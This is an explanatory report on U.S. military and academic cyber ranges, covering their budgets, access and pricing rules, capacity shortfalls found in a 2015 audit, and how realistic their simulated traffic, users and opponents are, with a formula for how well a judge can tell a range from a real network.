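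The two systems do different jobs. The training environment is an online service that has to work at several classification levels, and its budget covers new software as well as daily operation. U.S. Cyber Command's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Budget Estimates* (2024) schedules two new versions a year, from version 8 in early 2024 to version 13 in late 2026. The high cost is therefore partly due to continuing development.

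Cyber Command's budget line for the system starts in fiscal 2024, but the military had been using version 2 since 2020, so the line does not show the system's full cost. The earlier money must have come from other budgets.

Its spending has stayed closer to plan than spending on the National Cyber Range's expansion did. In March 2024, Cyber Command expected to need $127.0 million in fiscal 2026 and $123.3 million in 2027, and the later figures are within 2% of those estimates. This is weak evidence about whether the software arrived on time, but it suggests that a large range can have a fairly stable budget once it is in regular use.

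### Machines, software or people?

Cyber Command also published a breakdown of what it wanted to buy for the training environment in fiscal 2025. The request was for $158.3 million, slightly more than the system eventually cost:

| Category | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Event management and training features | $94.0 million | 59% |
| Infrastructure and connections | $51.8 million | 33% |
| Training scenarios and links with other military systems | $10.2 million | 6% |
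| Testing the system itself | $2.4 million | 2% |

The largest category is mostly software for scheduling events, building environments, managing courses and assessing trainees. Servers, storage and networks account for about a third. Labor costs are not listed separately, but nearly all of the money goes to contractors. One contract, for developing and integrating the system, is worth $87.7 million, and much of that presumably pays the wages of programmers and engineers.

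The breakdown is less precise than it looks. Cyber Command's request for fiscal 2024 was $115.0 million, and every category in it had the same share of the total as in 2025, to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Four separately estimated costs would be very unlikely to grow by the same proportion, so officials probably set a total and split it using fixed percentages. The table is still evidence of what Cyber Command expected to be expensive, but it is weak evidence of what the money bought.

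The budget documents for the National Cyber Range contain no comparable breakdown, but most of the money probably went to the people who planned events, wrote software and kept the range secure. The $19.7 million sustainment budget for fiscal 2016 had to cover both the range's refit and that year's events, so the new machines must have cost less than that unless another office paid for some of them. If the machines had been the main expense, the budget should have fallen after the refit, but it rose slightly the next year, to $20.8 million.

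Defense Daily's *Amid Heavy Operational Tempo, Lockheed Martin Awarded Extension For National Cyber Range* reports that demand for training had almost used up the maximum value of the company's contract to run the range, so the Army had to extend it. Servers cost about the same whether they are busy or idle, apart from electricity and wear. That more training used up the contract early therefore also suggests that it was paying largely for labour.

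That may change as software does more of the work. For fiscal 2026, the training environment's developers planned to use AI to support its help desk, build ranges faster and automate the opposing side in exercises, according to HigherGov. They also planned to use commercial data centres for some of the infrastructure. Each of these changes could reduce staff work on an event, but the developers would first have to pay people to build and check the automation.

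## Who gets time on a range, and who pays for it?

Most government ranges charge their users little or nothing, so they need some other way to decide who gets in. The National Cyber Range takes bookings from Pentagon offices and supplies the staff. The Persistent Cyber Training Environment is an online service that military teams can log in to at any time. Academic testbeds such as DETERLab accept almost any researcher with a project and leave users to build their own environments.

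| | Booked facility | Always-on service | Open testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | National Cyber Range | Persistent Cyber Training Environment | DETERLab and its successor, SPHERE |
| **Who can use it** | Pentagon programmes and military teams | Military cyber teams and partners in their exercises | Researchers and teachers; students through a teacher |
| **Who pays** | Central defence budget; customers cover their own costs | Central defence budget | Public research money |
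| **Who builds the environment** | Usually the range's staff | Trainers, often from stored material | The user |
| **What runs short** | Places for events, and staff | Computing capacity, and people to plan exercises | Free machines |

### Booking a place at the National Cyber Range

A central budget pays for the range's building, computers and staff, and customers pay only their own costs. The Pentagon calls this *institutional funding*. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says that in the range's parent programme, this funding also covers permanent network links between test sites, common software and a library of reusable parts. The office buying the drone's ground station would therefore get no bill for its 600 nodes, but it would have to lend its engineers for months of planning.

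One argument for paying this way is that offices might otherwise skip their tests. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) complained in *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of its fiscal 2016 annual report, that developers of offensive cyber tools sometimes skipped tests because they thought testing would take too much time and money. The office then sponsored several tests, which were quick and cheap and exposed problems that limited laboratory tests had missed.

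Using a range still takes time even when it's free, though, and a central budget can shrink. In 2011, according to the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), budget cuts were making the Pentagon's main cyber ranges unsustainable. The ranges received more money in the budget review for fiscal 2013, after the office proposed improvements.

The Test Resource Management Center lists the range's customers as the Defense Department's test, training, experimentation and acquisition communities. In fiscal 2016 they included Cyber Command, the Naval Air Systems Command, the Office of Naval Intelligence and several Army offices, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. A university or company would normally have to be part of a military project to use the range.

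Security restrictions keep most other people out of the building. The range is cleared to handle top-secret material, including *special access programmes*, which the Pentagon restricts to people it has individually approved. A briefing published by the National Security Archive describes the Orlando site as a SCIF, a set of rooms approved for the most sensitive intelligence, with two test rooms and a conference room. People without a security clearance generally need an escort in a SCIF. Customers elsewhere can connect over closed military networks, and there is a separate support centre for unclassified work.

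Most customers need the staff to run the whole event, so a range can run out of staff time before it runs out of machines. Self-service reduces the staff's work, but it only suits customers who already know how to plan and run a cyberattack.

The Test Resource Management Center has also placed small sets of servers, called Regional Service Delivery Points, closer to its users, at sites that include US Pacific Command and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Local teams can run tests on them without sending all their traffic across the country. The centre fielded two more in fiscal 2016 and planned a fifth for 2017, along with a central library of red, blue and gray environments.

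In March 2014 the Pentagon set up a joint body to coordinate its four main cyber ranges, but the charter left each range in charge of its own budget and schedule, according to the department's Inspector General (DoD OIG, 2015). A working group was to meet monthly, or less often if its chairman chose, to review users' requirements and try to settle disputes. Members had to tell the group about scheduling problems, and the group could refer disputes to more senior officials, but it couldn't simply replace a training exercise with an aircraft test.

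### The audit of December 2015

From April 2014 to August 2015, the Defense Department's Inspector General examined whether four ranges could meet the demand for cyber exercises: the National Cyber Range; a closed network run from Norfolk, Virginia; a range that copies the Pentagon's own information network; and a site in Suffolk, Virginia, that specialises in command and control. The Pentagon had budgeted an extra $172.3 million for the four between fiscal 2014 and 2018, but the Inspector General concluded that they still had too little capacity for the expected demand.

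Much of that demand came from the Cyber Mission Force, which the Pentagon began assembling in 2013 and planned to give 133 teams and 6,187 people. To count as fully ready, each team had to complete a joint exercise such as Cyber Flag, then another every year to stay certified. A Joint Staff paper of September 2014 forecast that this would take 133 exercises a year by fiscal 2017, 71% more than in 2013. That implies about 78 exercises in 2013. The forecast seems to assume one exercise for each team, but an exercise like Cyber Flag trains several teams together, so the number of separate events could have been much lower.

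Weapons programmes also wanted more range time. A Pentagon rule of March 2014 required them to begin security testing as early as possible, which increased the number of tests. Military commands also had orders to include realistic cyberattacks in their major exercises.

The ranges would have struggled to keep up even with more machines, because exercises take so long to prepare. A Cyber Command official told the auditors that a major one takes 8 to 12 months to plan, and a complicated one as many as 18. One round of Cyber Guard took 10 months from planning to execution. If all 133 exercises in the forecast needed ten months, about 111 of them would be in preparation at any moment:

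133 exercises a year × 10/12 of a year ≈ 111 exercises

Smaller exercises presumably need less time, but extra servers would not shorten the meetings in which participants agree on a scenario. Five of the six exercises from fiscal 2012 to 2014 that the auditors reviewed also used at least two ranges, so planners had to fit each of those five into more than one range's schedule.

Range time already appeared to be short. Officials at the National Cyber Range expected demand to exceed capacity in fiscal 2015, and to do so significantly in 2016. At a Cyber Flag exercise in Nevada in the autumn of 2014, observers informally polled participants and found that few teams had had a chance to train together beforehand. The auditors warned that teams might not be ready by their deadline at the end of fiscal 2016, and that new equipment might be late for its security tests. By the time the report came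 out, the Pentagon had moved the teams' deadline to fiscal 2018.

The auditors blamed the gap partly on poor coordination between Cyber Command, the largest user, and the ranges. In May 2014 the command drafted a list of what it needed from a range. On 5 June it emailed the draft to the ranges and asked for comments within six days. Only one of the four ranges, the Suffolk site, replied in time. The managers of the Norfolk network later said they had thought the command only wanted them to check the general wording and whether the requirements applied to them. The command released the list in August with only the Suffolk site's comments.

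The two sides did better the following year. By April 2015 the ranges had sorted the command's requirements into those they could meet at once, those they could meet fairly soon, and those that needed substantial new resources. DoD OIG praised this work and made no recommendation about it. Its other complaint was that the ranges' joint body had no plan for ranking competing requests, and it recommended that the body write one.

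The chairman of the joint body disagreed with the finding. He wrote that the ranges had met every request for a test, a training event or a rehearsal, and that "no one has been turned away." He argued that the real obstacle was money, since his group had submitted its requirements to the Pentagon's investment boards and nobody had funded them. He added that ranges alone couldn't train the force, because teams also needed classrooms, courses and scenarios.

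The auditors agreed that the ranges had met the needs of the joint exercises held from fiscal 2012 to 2014, and that a lack of funding limited what the ranges could do. But they replied that the chairman had repeated their main point, that growing demand could leave teams and new equipment waiting. He accepted the recommendation and sent a one-page illustrated timeline as his plan. The auditors found that it set no priorities and gave no dates for delivering the capacity, and asked him to comment again by 19 January 2016. Cyber Command accepted that coordination had been poor.

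Both sides could be right, because refusals are a poor measure of unmet demand. A count of refusals leaves out the team that gets one exercise a year when it needs three, the office that settles for a smaller test, and the office that hears about the ten months of planning and never asks. Waiting times and the number of teams without a certificate would have been better evidence. The observers' poll in Nevada supports the auditors, although it was informal. The size of the future shortage is harder to judge, because the number of weapons tests that officials expected is blacked out in the public version of the report.

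### What happened the next year

The range's officials were right about fiscal 2016. The National Cyber Range ran at 125% of the capacity it had originally been given, and training used 53% of what was available, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. If "available" means everything the range provided that year, training alone took about two-thirds of the original capacity:

53% × 125% ≈ 66%

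That left the equivalent of 59% of the original capacity for weapons tests and all other work. Without the extra 25%, the same amount of training would have reduced this to 34%. So the range met much of the new demand by growing, and testing did not collapse. We can't tell from the figures how many aircraft or ships went without a test or waited for one.

They also leave out a shortage of skilled red teams. Testing a weapon system takes a red team to attack it as well as a network. DOT&E reported that demand for the Pentagon's red teams had more than doubled while private companies hired away many of the best people. Requests increasingly went unmet, which delayed some tests. An office could therefore get a free place on a range and still have no red team.

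DOT&E also thought that having separate officials for test and training ranges made sharing harder. In fiscal 2016 the Pentagon funded the two kinds of range separately as well. DOT&E wanted a single official with authority over the budgets and staff of all the ranges, who could also approve commercial ranges for military use. With separate officials, one can defend testing when training takes more than half of a shared range. But if the two officials disagree about who should have a given week, someone above them still has to decide.

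### Logging in from anywhere

Cyber teams have to train all year, whereas a weapon system may be tested on a range only a few times in its life. The large exercises were too rare to provide that training. In the defence act for 2014, Congress told the Pentagon to adapt one or more existing ranges for training cyber units. In the act for 2016, it directed the department to create what became the Persistent Cyber Training Environment. The Army's simulation and training office, PEO STRI, buys and develops it on behalf of Cyber Command and the other services.

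Supporters compared the idea to the National Training Center, the Army's large site for practising ground combat, because cyber forces had nothing like it, according to HSToday's *U.S. Cyber Command's Training Platform Can Now Use Operational Cyber Tools*. In fiscal 2015, Cyber Command and the Joint Staff installed a stopgap training platform at Suffolk, which teams reached through the Norfolk network. In its 2017 budget papers (*Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*), the Army planned to add event management software to a new platform the next year and give it to the services' cyber commands. Version 2, released in the summer of 2020, was the first to meet the need for standardised training, according to U.S. Cyber Command.

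Users log in remotely through an online client, so they don't have to travel to a secure building in Florida. The environments run on groups of servers in several regions. Access still depends on clearance, with separate versions for unclassified work, secret work that the Pentagon can share with allies, and top-secret work.

The service also stores training material that all branches of the military can share. The 2015 audit had criticised the four ranges for having no common way to save an environment as a template and reuse it. If an Air Force team builds a replica of a power company's network for an exercise, a Navy team could later find it, start a fresh copy, and practise without asking a range's engineers to build anything. Cyber Command's plans for fiscal 2025 included software to build more of these environments automatically.

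Cyber Command says the infrastructure and licences support the whole Cyber Mission Force, which would mean roughly the 6,187 people in the original plan. That figure is how many people the service should be able to support, not how many log in each week. People outside the force also use the service. Ryan notes that Cyber Flag connected participants across nine time zones in 2022, and U.S. Cyber Command describes a later round in which on-site and remote participants again worked together on the same fictional networks.

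An always-on service mostly removes the need to schedule small events, but large exercises still take months of planning. They may take even longer to plan as users become more ambitious. A member of the programme office told DefenseScoop that training began with fairly simple environments, and that users then wanted intelligence reports built into the events as well. The platform grew more complicated as it gained features and users. Easier access probably shifted some of the shortage from machines to people who can design a good exercise.

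It is less clear whether all this makes teams better at their work. The training environment is one of six linked systems that Cyber Command is assembling for its operations. In its fiscal 2025 assessment, *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, the testing office DOT&E noted that the training environment had regular operational tests that year, as well as tests of its resistance to cyberattack. But nobody tested all six systems together, and the office judged that operational testing of the individual systems had not been sufficient to show whether they were effective and suitable for their users.

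Part of the difficulty is that developers constantly revise the software, and DOT&E found that test agencies, which are used to judging a finished aircraft or radio, could not keep up. The training environment gets two new versions a year, so a thorough six-month test might end just as a new version replaces the one tested. DOT&E recommended a regular schedule of dedicated tests, starting in fiscal 2026, and noted that it had also made its recommendations in the two previous years.

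### Open testbeds and classroom ranges

DETERLab, the academic testbed in California, had far fewer conditions. It was free for research, teaching, and companies that wanted to develop or test a product, according to DETERLab's *Quickstart*. Researchers in universities, government and industry could apply. The leader of a project applied first, and the other members joined afterward. Students had to ask a professor to apply for them. The staff therefore dealt with one responsible person per project, which is much less work than vetting every user.

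DETERLab users had full control of their machines and did nearly everything themselves. The staff helped with problems on the testbed but warned that they didn't have the resources to help individuals install software. This let a small team serve many more people than the National Cyber Range could with its full service.

The USC Information Sciences Institute reports that 389 research teams and 230 classes used DETERLab over about two decades. The research teams came from 278 institutions and had members in 46 countries. Students outnumbered researchers by about 19 to 1, and students in a class tend to need machines at the same time, shortly before an assignment is due. DETERLab therefore limited how many nodes each class could hold. When a class reached its limit, students who needed more nodes had to wait for classmates to release some.

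Researchers who needed machines on a particular day could ask DETERLab for a reservation. The staff sometimes set nodes aside for them and sometimes started the experiment the night before, when most of the testbed was free. Very rarely, the staff closed part of the testbed for a large demonstration. DETERLab promised at least two weeks' notice of these closures and did not interrupt experiments that were already running.

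DETERLab's successor, SPHERE, will be free to all researchers and teachers for non-profit use, according to USENIX (2024). Users will reserve machines for their exclusive use. The non-profit condition is narrower than DETERLab's rules, so a start-up that could once have tested its product for free may have to pay or go elsewhere. But SPHERE is expanding the subjects it covers. USC Information Sciences Institute's poster *SPHERE* (2026) advertises the testbed for research on AI as well as security and privacy, and lists AI research tools among its current and planned additions.

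Some teaching ranges do charge. Maryland's public colleges can use the U.S. Cyber Range under an agreement described by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Each college appoints an administrator, who invites professors, monitors enrolment and checks the bills. The college gets its own copy of the range's infrastructure, so it doesn't have to buy servers or hire people to run them. Teachers can then set up machines for a course without waiting for the range's staff, as U.S. Cyber Range's *Range Platform* explains.

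The U.S. Cyber Range offers different payment plans, and its help pages include advice on reducing the bill and a guide for students who pay for themselves. The Virginia Cyber Range, a state range, has nearly the same guides. Instructors get an account, create a course and invite their students. But the Virginia range has no payment guide for students, which suggests that they don't pay.

### What free use does to demand

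Suppose the drone's engineers value a two-week test at $500,000, because it is likely to find flaws that would be expensive to fix later, and a third week of extra checks at only $30,000. The range cost about $87,000 per week of use in 2016. If it charged that much, the engineers would book two weeks, but if it were free, they would book three.

Giving an office a free third week on a half-empty range does no harm, because the staff and machines are there anyway and a fee would only discourage a useful test. If the range is full, that week might displace another office's first, which could be worth far more. The National Cyber Range was full by fiscal 2016. Free use had made sense as a way to attract customers, but it became harder to defend once offices had to wait for time.

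Even so, charging the full price could have made things worse. The office that buys a drone pays for the test, but the crews who fly it suffer most if somebody hijacks it, so the office may undervalue the test. The testing office's experience with offensive tools shows that the danger is real. For military teams, a fee would mostly move money from one defence budget to another, since they must join an exercise every year whatever it costs. A range could give each customer a free allowance and charge beyond it, or rank requests by importance, as the auditors wanted. The drawback of ranking is that every office will insist its test is vital.

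Free use also encourages waste. DETERLab asked users to release their machines when an experiment ended, but said they forgot all the time, so it used software to look for idle experiments. A college that gets a bill from the U.S. Cyber Range has its own reason to switch off idle machines. Small fees might also reduce waste on a research testbed, but they would keep out some students and poorer universities.

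Demand for a free AI agent testbed could grow much faster than it did on any of these ranges. A military team can attend only so many exercises, and a student has other classes, but a developer can request 10,000 runs instead of 100 by changing one number in a script. With the water company's network of twelve nodes, 1,000 simultaneous runs would need 12,000 nodes, which is more than DARPA asked for in a single test in 2008.

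Developers might also want to train their models in the testbed's environments, which usually takes many more runs than testing does. Training people used just over half of the National Cyber Range's capacity, but training models could use nearly all of a testbed's. It would also make the environments unreliable as tests of those models. A public testbed would probably need to limit each user's computing time from its first day, and to set a separate allowance for training if it permitted any.

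### What clearance rules would do to outside researchers

If a testbed for AI agents copied the National Cyber Range's rules, many of the people who study these agents could not use it because they could not get an American security clearance. A government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the application, and with few exceptions only citizens qualify. DETERLab's researchers worked in 46 countries. Most of those outside the United States would have been ineligible, as would many of the foreign graduate students in American laboratories.

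Researchers who got into a secret environment would have trouble publishing. University researchers usually want to describe the environment, release the data and let others repeat the experiment, but officials would have to review each step first. Results that outsiders can't check are worth less to science, even if they are very useful to the government.

Companies could manage the clearances more easily, since they can hire people who already have them. Getting their models onto a range would be harder. An AI company normally runs its best models in large commercial data centres and lets customers reach them over the internet. A closed military range can't allow that connection, so the company would have to install the model inside, on suitable hardware, and trust the range's operators to protect it. Small developers and outside evaluators who can only reach the model over the internet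 couldn't test it on the range unless the company agreed to help.

Some secrecy would still be necessary. An environment that copies a real power station, down to its unrepaired flaws, could help an attacker who studied it. The Persistent Cyber Training Environment handles a similar problem with separate versions at different levels of secrecy, and a public testbed could do the same. Any approved project could use invented companies with well-known flaws, and only copies of real systems would require a clearance. However, this separation makes capacity harder to share. If the secret side is idle in the week before a conference deadline, students waiting for the open side may not be able to use its machines.

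## How realistic are cyber ranges, and how can realism be measured?

Cyber ranges reproduce computers well but simulate their users poorly. A mail program runs the same way on a range as in an office, but a range can't copy the office's employees. Mistakes in simulating people can ruin a test. The best-documented case is a pair of evaluations that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA in 1998 and 1999, in which a detector could score well without being able to recognise an attack.

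### The parts of fidelity

Fidelity has at least six parts, and each is cheap to copy only up to a point:

| Part | Cheap to copy | Expensive to copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines and software** | Common operating systems and applications | Old versions, odd settings, software that needs special hardware |
| **Network layout** | The connections on the official diagram | Forgotten machines and undocumented connections |
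| **Background traffic** | Its volume, and the mix of web, mail and other services | Its oddities, such as malformed messages |
| **Users** | Routine browsing, mail and documents | Habits, working relationships, reactions to surprises |
| **Defenders** | Their tools and written procedures | Their experience, and how thinly they spread their attention |
| **Physical equipment** | A simple model of a pump or tank | Real controllers, and the way machinery fails |

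Most of the items that take little effort are already written down or can be downloaded. Staff have to put much more work into the items that nobody recorded, because they must first discover them.

A cyber range's realism depends partly on how many defenders it has for its size, which is easy to overlook. In fiscal 2017, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, saw successful defences only on small networks, which typically had at least one defender for every few hundred accounts. Red teams found it easy to stay hidden on large networks, such as an Air Force one with about 800,000 users. Five defenders who spend a week watching the drone test's 600 nodes, with no other duties, will probably catch attacks that they would miss on a real base.

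Industrial sites also have activity that no user starts. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes a testbed for long, stealthy attacks on factories. The paper divides normal behaviour into human activity, the operation of the plant, and background noise. If a copy of the water company simulated busy office workers but not the normal operation of the pumping station, an intruder's commands to the pumps would stand out far more than they would at the real company.

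### A fictional air force base

An *intrusion detection system* is software that watches a network or a computer for signs of attack. Testing one requires innocent activity as well as attacks, because a detector that flags everything would catch every attack but be useless in practice. Recordings of real traffic contain private mail and passwords, and attacking the network of a working military base could disrupt its operations. Lincoln Laboratory therefore generated its own traffic on an isolated network, as Lippmann, Haines and colleagues explain in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*.

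The network represented a fictional base called Eyrie. In 1999, four real computers served as the main targets. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers, managers and other users, who sent mail, browsed websites, transferred files and logged in to distant machines. A modified version of Linux made a few computers appear as thousands, each with its own network address. People did the tasks that were too complicated to automate. The team matched the amount of traffic, the mix of services and the daily rhythm to measurements from a small Air Force base, so most of the activity fell between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m.

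Eight organisations entered 18 systems in Lincoln Laboratory's 1999 evaluation. They received three weeks of recordings to prepare with, including two weeks without attacks so that detectors could learn what was normal. Three months later they received two more weeks of recordings, with 201 attacks of 58 types hidden in them. The laboratory ranked the systems by the share of attacks they caught while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. The best four caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

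### McHugh's critique

*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2000 critique by John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University, dealt mainly with the 1998 round. His most important objection was that nobody had checked whether the artificial traffic caused as many false alarms as real traffic would. Lincoln Laboratory had matched the word frequencies in its mail to those in real mail, but a detector may be reacting to something other than word frequencies. Real networks are full of "crud": broken packets, floods of traffic from faulty software, and strange but harmless messages. Detectors can mistake crud for an attack, so they will look better on a network without any.

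The traffic was also light, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four days that McHugh checked. A single building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged about 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a detector that raised ten a day at Eyrie might raise 100 or more in that building. Lippmann and colleagues acknowledged that large companies and universities had much more traffic, but said the simulated traffic was typical of the base they had measured.

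McHugh also thought the mix of attacks was unrealistic. The 1998 data contained 64 probes, in which an attacker only looks for weaknesses, and 114 attempts by ordinary users to take full control of a machine. On real networks, probes were by far the most common attack. An overall detection rate for this mix was therefore a poor guide to how a detector would do in practice. And since nearly all the serious attacks hit the same few computers, a participant could have cut false alarms by setting a detector to ignore all the others, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this.

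He did not claim to have proved the results wrong, either. He answered the question of whether the flaws mattered with "Perhaps and perhaps not." He argued that the evaluators were responsible for showing that an artificial environment had not changed the outcome, and that a small pilot study could have shown this.

### A detector that should not have worked

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) supplied the missing evidence. Data crosses a network in small packets, each with a header that gives the sender's address and other delivery details. Mahoney and Chan wanted a detector that "could not possibly work", so they wrote one that checked only one byte of the header in the first packet of each incoming connection. It recorded every value of that byte during training, then raised an alarm at any value not on the list.

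The best version used the third byte of the sender's address. It caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms over the two weeks. That result would have put it close to the top systems of 1999.

Raising an alarm at every new outside address worked because of how Lincoln Laboratory had built the Eyrie base. Only 29 outside addresses connected to it in the two attack-free weeks, so a new one was very likely to be an attacker's. On a real university server, Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 outside addresses in about four times as many connections. There, the same alarm would have been useless, because 45% of those addresses connected only once.

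Many attacks could also be recognized by a counter that each packet carries, which drops by one whenever a router passes the packet on. In these attacks, the counter was one lower than in normal traffic. Mahoney and Chan believed this was because the attacks and the normal traffic came from different physical machines. The normal traffic also varied less than real traffic. Programs that requested web pages identified themselves in 5 different ways at Eyrie and in 807 on the real server, where some requests contained spelling mistakes.

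Mahoney and Chan then mixed the recordings with an equal number of hours of traffic from the university server. The best version of the one-byte detector now caught nothing. They also tested LERAD, a serious detector they had written earlier, which caught 87 attacks in the original data and 30 in the mixture. Using rules they called somewhat subjective, they judged that 49 of the 87 original detections (56%) had a sensible cause, compared with 25 of the 30 in the mixture (83%).

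So nearly half of LERAD's original successes probably came from flaws in the simulation. The real traffic was also an imperfect comparison, because it came from one university server about three years later, and newer software could explain some of the differences. But any public server gets visitors from thousands of addresses, so the one-byte detector would very likely have failed on other real networks too.

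### Was a flawed test better than none?

The main defence of the evaluations is that researchers had no other data to share. Public recordings of real traffic left out the contents of messages to protect people's privacy, which made them useless for many detectors. McHugh called the project the only large-scale attempt he knew of at an objective evaluation, and reported that several researchers credited it with much of their progress. More than 90 sites had downloaded at least part of the 1998 data by the time Lippmann and colleagues described the second round. Even Mahoney and Chan wanted to repair the data rather than discard it, because it was so expensive to make. They thought most of the attacks were realistic and only the background traffic needed replacing.

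This defence works better for the finding that detectors missed new attacks than for the false-alarm rates. In 1998, the best systems caught roughly 80% of familiar attacks in two of the four categories, but fewer than 25% of new ones. The flaws tended to make attacks easier to spot, so detectors that missed the new attacks at Eyrie would probably have missed them elsewhere. McHugh accepted this finding, although he thought researchers could have reached it with much less work. The false-alarm rates were much less trustworthy because they depended directly on the background traffic.

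Some participants also complained to McHugh that the evaluation had taken between a third and a half of their total effort and given them little in return. The data stayed in use long after its problems were public. In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) described it as still widely used and found another flaw, extreme variation in the traffic over time. The shared test was probably better than none in 1999, but ten years later a researcher who improved a detector's score on it might only have been learning more about Eyrie's simulated traffic.

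Lincoln Laboratory itself moved on from fixed recordings. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* (Haines, Rossey and Lippmann) introduced LARIAT, a testbed meant to make it easier for others to develop and evaluate detectors. Users of a traffic generator can correct a flaw and rerun the test, which is impossible with a recording.

### How simulated users work

A simple traffic generator sends packets that look like web or mail traffic. This is enough to put load on a network, but it leaves no browsing history, saved documents or login records for an intruder to find. Newer systems operate real programs instead.

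One widely used example is GHOSTS, which Updyke, Dobson and colleagues (2018) presented in *GHOSTS in the Machine*. They work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which the Pentagon funds. On the water company's network, GHOSTS could play a clerk who opens the browser installed on her computer, reads a supplier's website, writes a spreadsheet and saves it on the file server. Sending an imitation web request would be easier, but Updyke and colleagues expected players to notice such shortcuts. They also hide the software's control messages from players.

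Each character has a role and a *knowledge horizon*, which covers what the character knows and could realistically know, how much of the exercise has passed, and how much remains. A clerk, for example, shouldn't write to a colleague about a break-in before anyone has told her. Characters can also do nothing for a while, as people do.

Updyke and colleagues wanted players to be unable to tell the simulated characters from real people. In a survey after one exercise, participants rated its realism highly, and those who rated it more realistic also tended to rate the training as more valuable. This is encouraging but weak evidence. People who enjoyed the exercise may have given high marks for everything, and defenders chasing an intruder have little time to study a simulated clerk's browsing.

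Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *PHASE*, using traffic recorded at a university over three terms. They trained an AI model to distinguish computers used by people from devices such as printers, servers and thermostats. The model classified each machine from a whole day of its connections, minute by minute, and was right more than 90% of the time. They then applied it to 14 machines run by a user simulator from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. On a scale from 0 (not human) to 1 (human), the simulated users averaged between 0.24 and 0.31, depending on which term's data had trained the model.

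One cause was that the simulated users exchanged too little data when people are busy. The standard settings also lacked the hour-long gaps that meetings and lunches leave in a working day, though they did include pauses. When Lamp and colleagues added an hour's rest after each batch of tasks, the scores rose.

The simulator's low scores may partly reflect the machines it ran on. Lamp and colleagues used virtual machines with a server version of Linux, and the model that scored the simulator had learned to classify servers as non-human. They also used the same model to help design the improved version, so a different model might not have scored that version higher than the original.

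Other systems differ mainly in who decides what the simulated users do. In *ACTING* (2026), which describes a platform for linking cyber ranges, trainers give each user a schedule of actions, which they can change during the exercise. Dey, Costé and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range*, controlled each workstation from outside with a mixture of fixed rules and deep learning. They also generated conversations and documents to give the users something plausible to write about.

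The latest version of GHOSTS can use generative AI to control its characters, which makes their behaviour vary between runs. This variation is useful in training exercises, because defenders would soon learn a fixed routine. It is a drawback when a researcher wants to compare two detectors or run an AI agent hundreds of times. If a simulated clerk opens an infected attachment in one run and deletes it in the next, the score depends partly on the clerk's choice. Testers can record the characters' actions once and replay them, but then the characters can't respond to anything new that an attacker does. Otherwise, testers need enough runs for the differences to average out.

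### Opponents without enough time

An April 2015 assessment by a working group for the Pentagon's four main cyber ranges found that the ranges needed more traffic, with more varied content, and automated or partly automated opponents, according to an audit that year by the Defense Department's inspector general. Officials at the National Cyber Range also reported difficulty building blue, red and gray environments.

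Automated opponents would help because skilled people are scarce. *Cyber Reactive Adversary Framework for Training* (Guarino, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2023) argues that the need for human experts to play the enemy is a major reason training still takes place in large, expensive exercises that are held too rarely.

The same requests were still open ten years after the audit. In the fiscal 2025 edition of *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E asked for ranges with neutral and malicious traffic, networks that represent real targets, and better imitations of opposing forces. It made similar requests in the fiscal 2024 edition and noted that test teams lacked expertise in cloud systems, industrial controls and the networks inside aircraft. The office exists partly to ask for better testing, so its lists don't prove that the ranges failed to improve. Networks also change, so a range that was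 realistic in 2015 would have too few cloud services today.

Even on a perfect copy of a network, test results can be misleading if the attackers have too little time. A real intruder may spend months on a network. In 2017, DOT&E warned that many military exercises lasted about five days and left little time for realistic cyberattacks, which could give commanders false confidence. Red teams with longer to plan and attack often found more weaknesses. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's cybersecurity tests aren't realistic, tough enough* (2022) reports that four years later, the office's main complaints about simulated attackers included too little time on the network, limited tools and unrealistic rules. These complaints covered tests and exercises on working networks as well as on ranges. On a range, a red team can attack for as long as the schedule allows without endangering a real mission.

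### Measuring the difference

The discussion so far has used "realistic" loosely. One way to make it precise is to imagine a judge who sees either a range or a real network, with equal odds, and has to say which it is. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The best possible judge achieves:

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

Here TV is the *total variation distance* between the range and the real network. It is the most that the probability of seeing something can differ between the two. TV is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if the judge can always tell them apart.

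The formula follows from counting the judge's correct answers. Suppose the judge says "range" whenever some sign *A* appears, and that *A* appears with probability *P*(*A*) on a range and *Q*(*A*) on a real network. The judge is right about a share *P*(*A*) of ranges and 1 − *Q*(*A*) of real networks, so the average accuracy is 1/2 + (*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*))/2. The best judge uses the sign, or combination of signs, that maximizes *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*), and TV is that maximum.

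For example, suppose that 90% of range machines still have the name that the set-up software gave them, as do 5% of real ones. If the judge sees one machine and only its name, TV is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85:

1/2 + 0.85/2 = 92.5%

Small differences between a range and a real network become easier to detect as the judge sees more traffic. Mail programs normally begin a connection with a greeting. They always did in the attack-free weeks at Eyrie, but about 3% of connections on Mahoney and Chan's university server began some other way. A judge who sees one connection can use this difference to reach an accuracy of only 51.5%. But if connections are independent, a real server has a 95% chance of at least one missing greeting in 100 connections, since 1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95. A judge who waits for 100 connections, and says "range" only if all of them begin with a greeting, will be right nearly 98% of the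 time.

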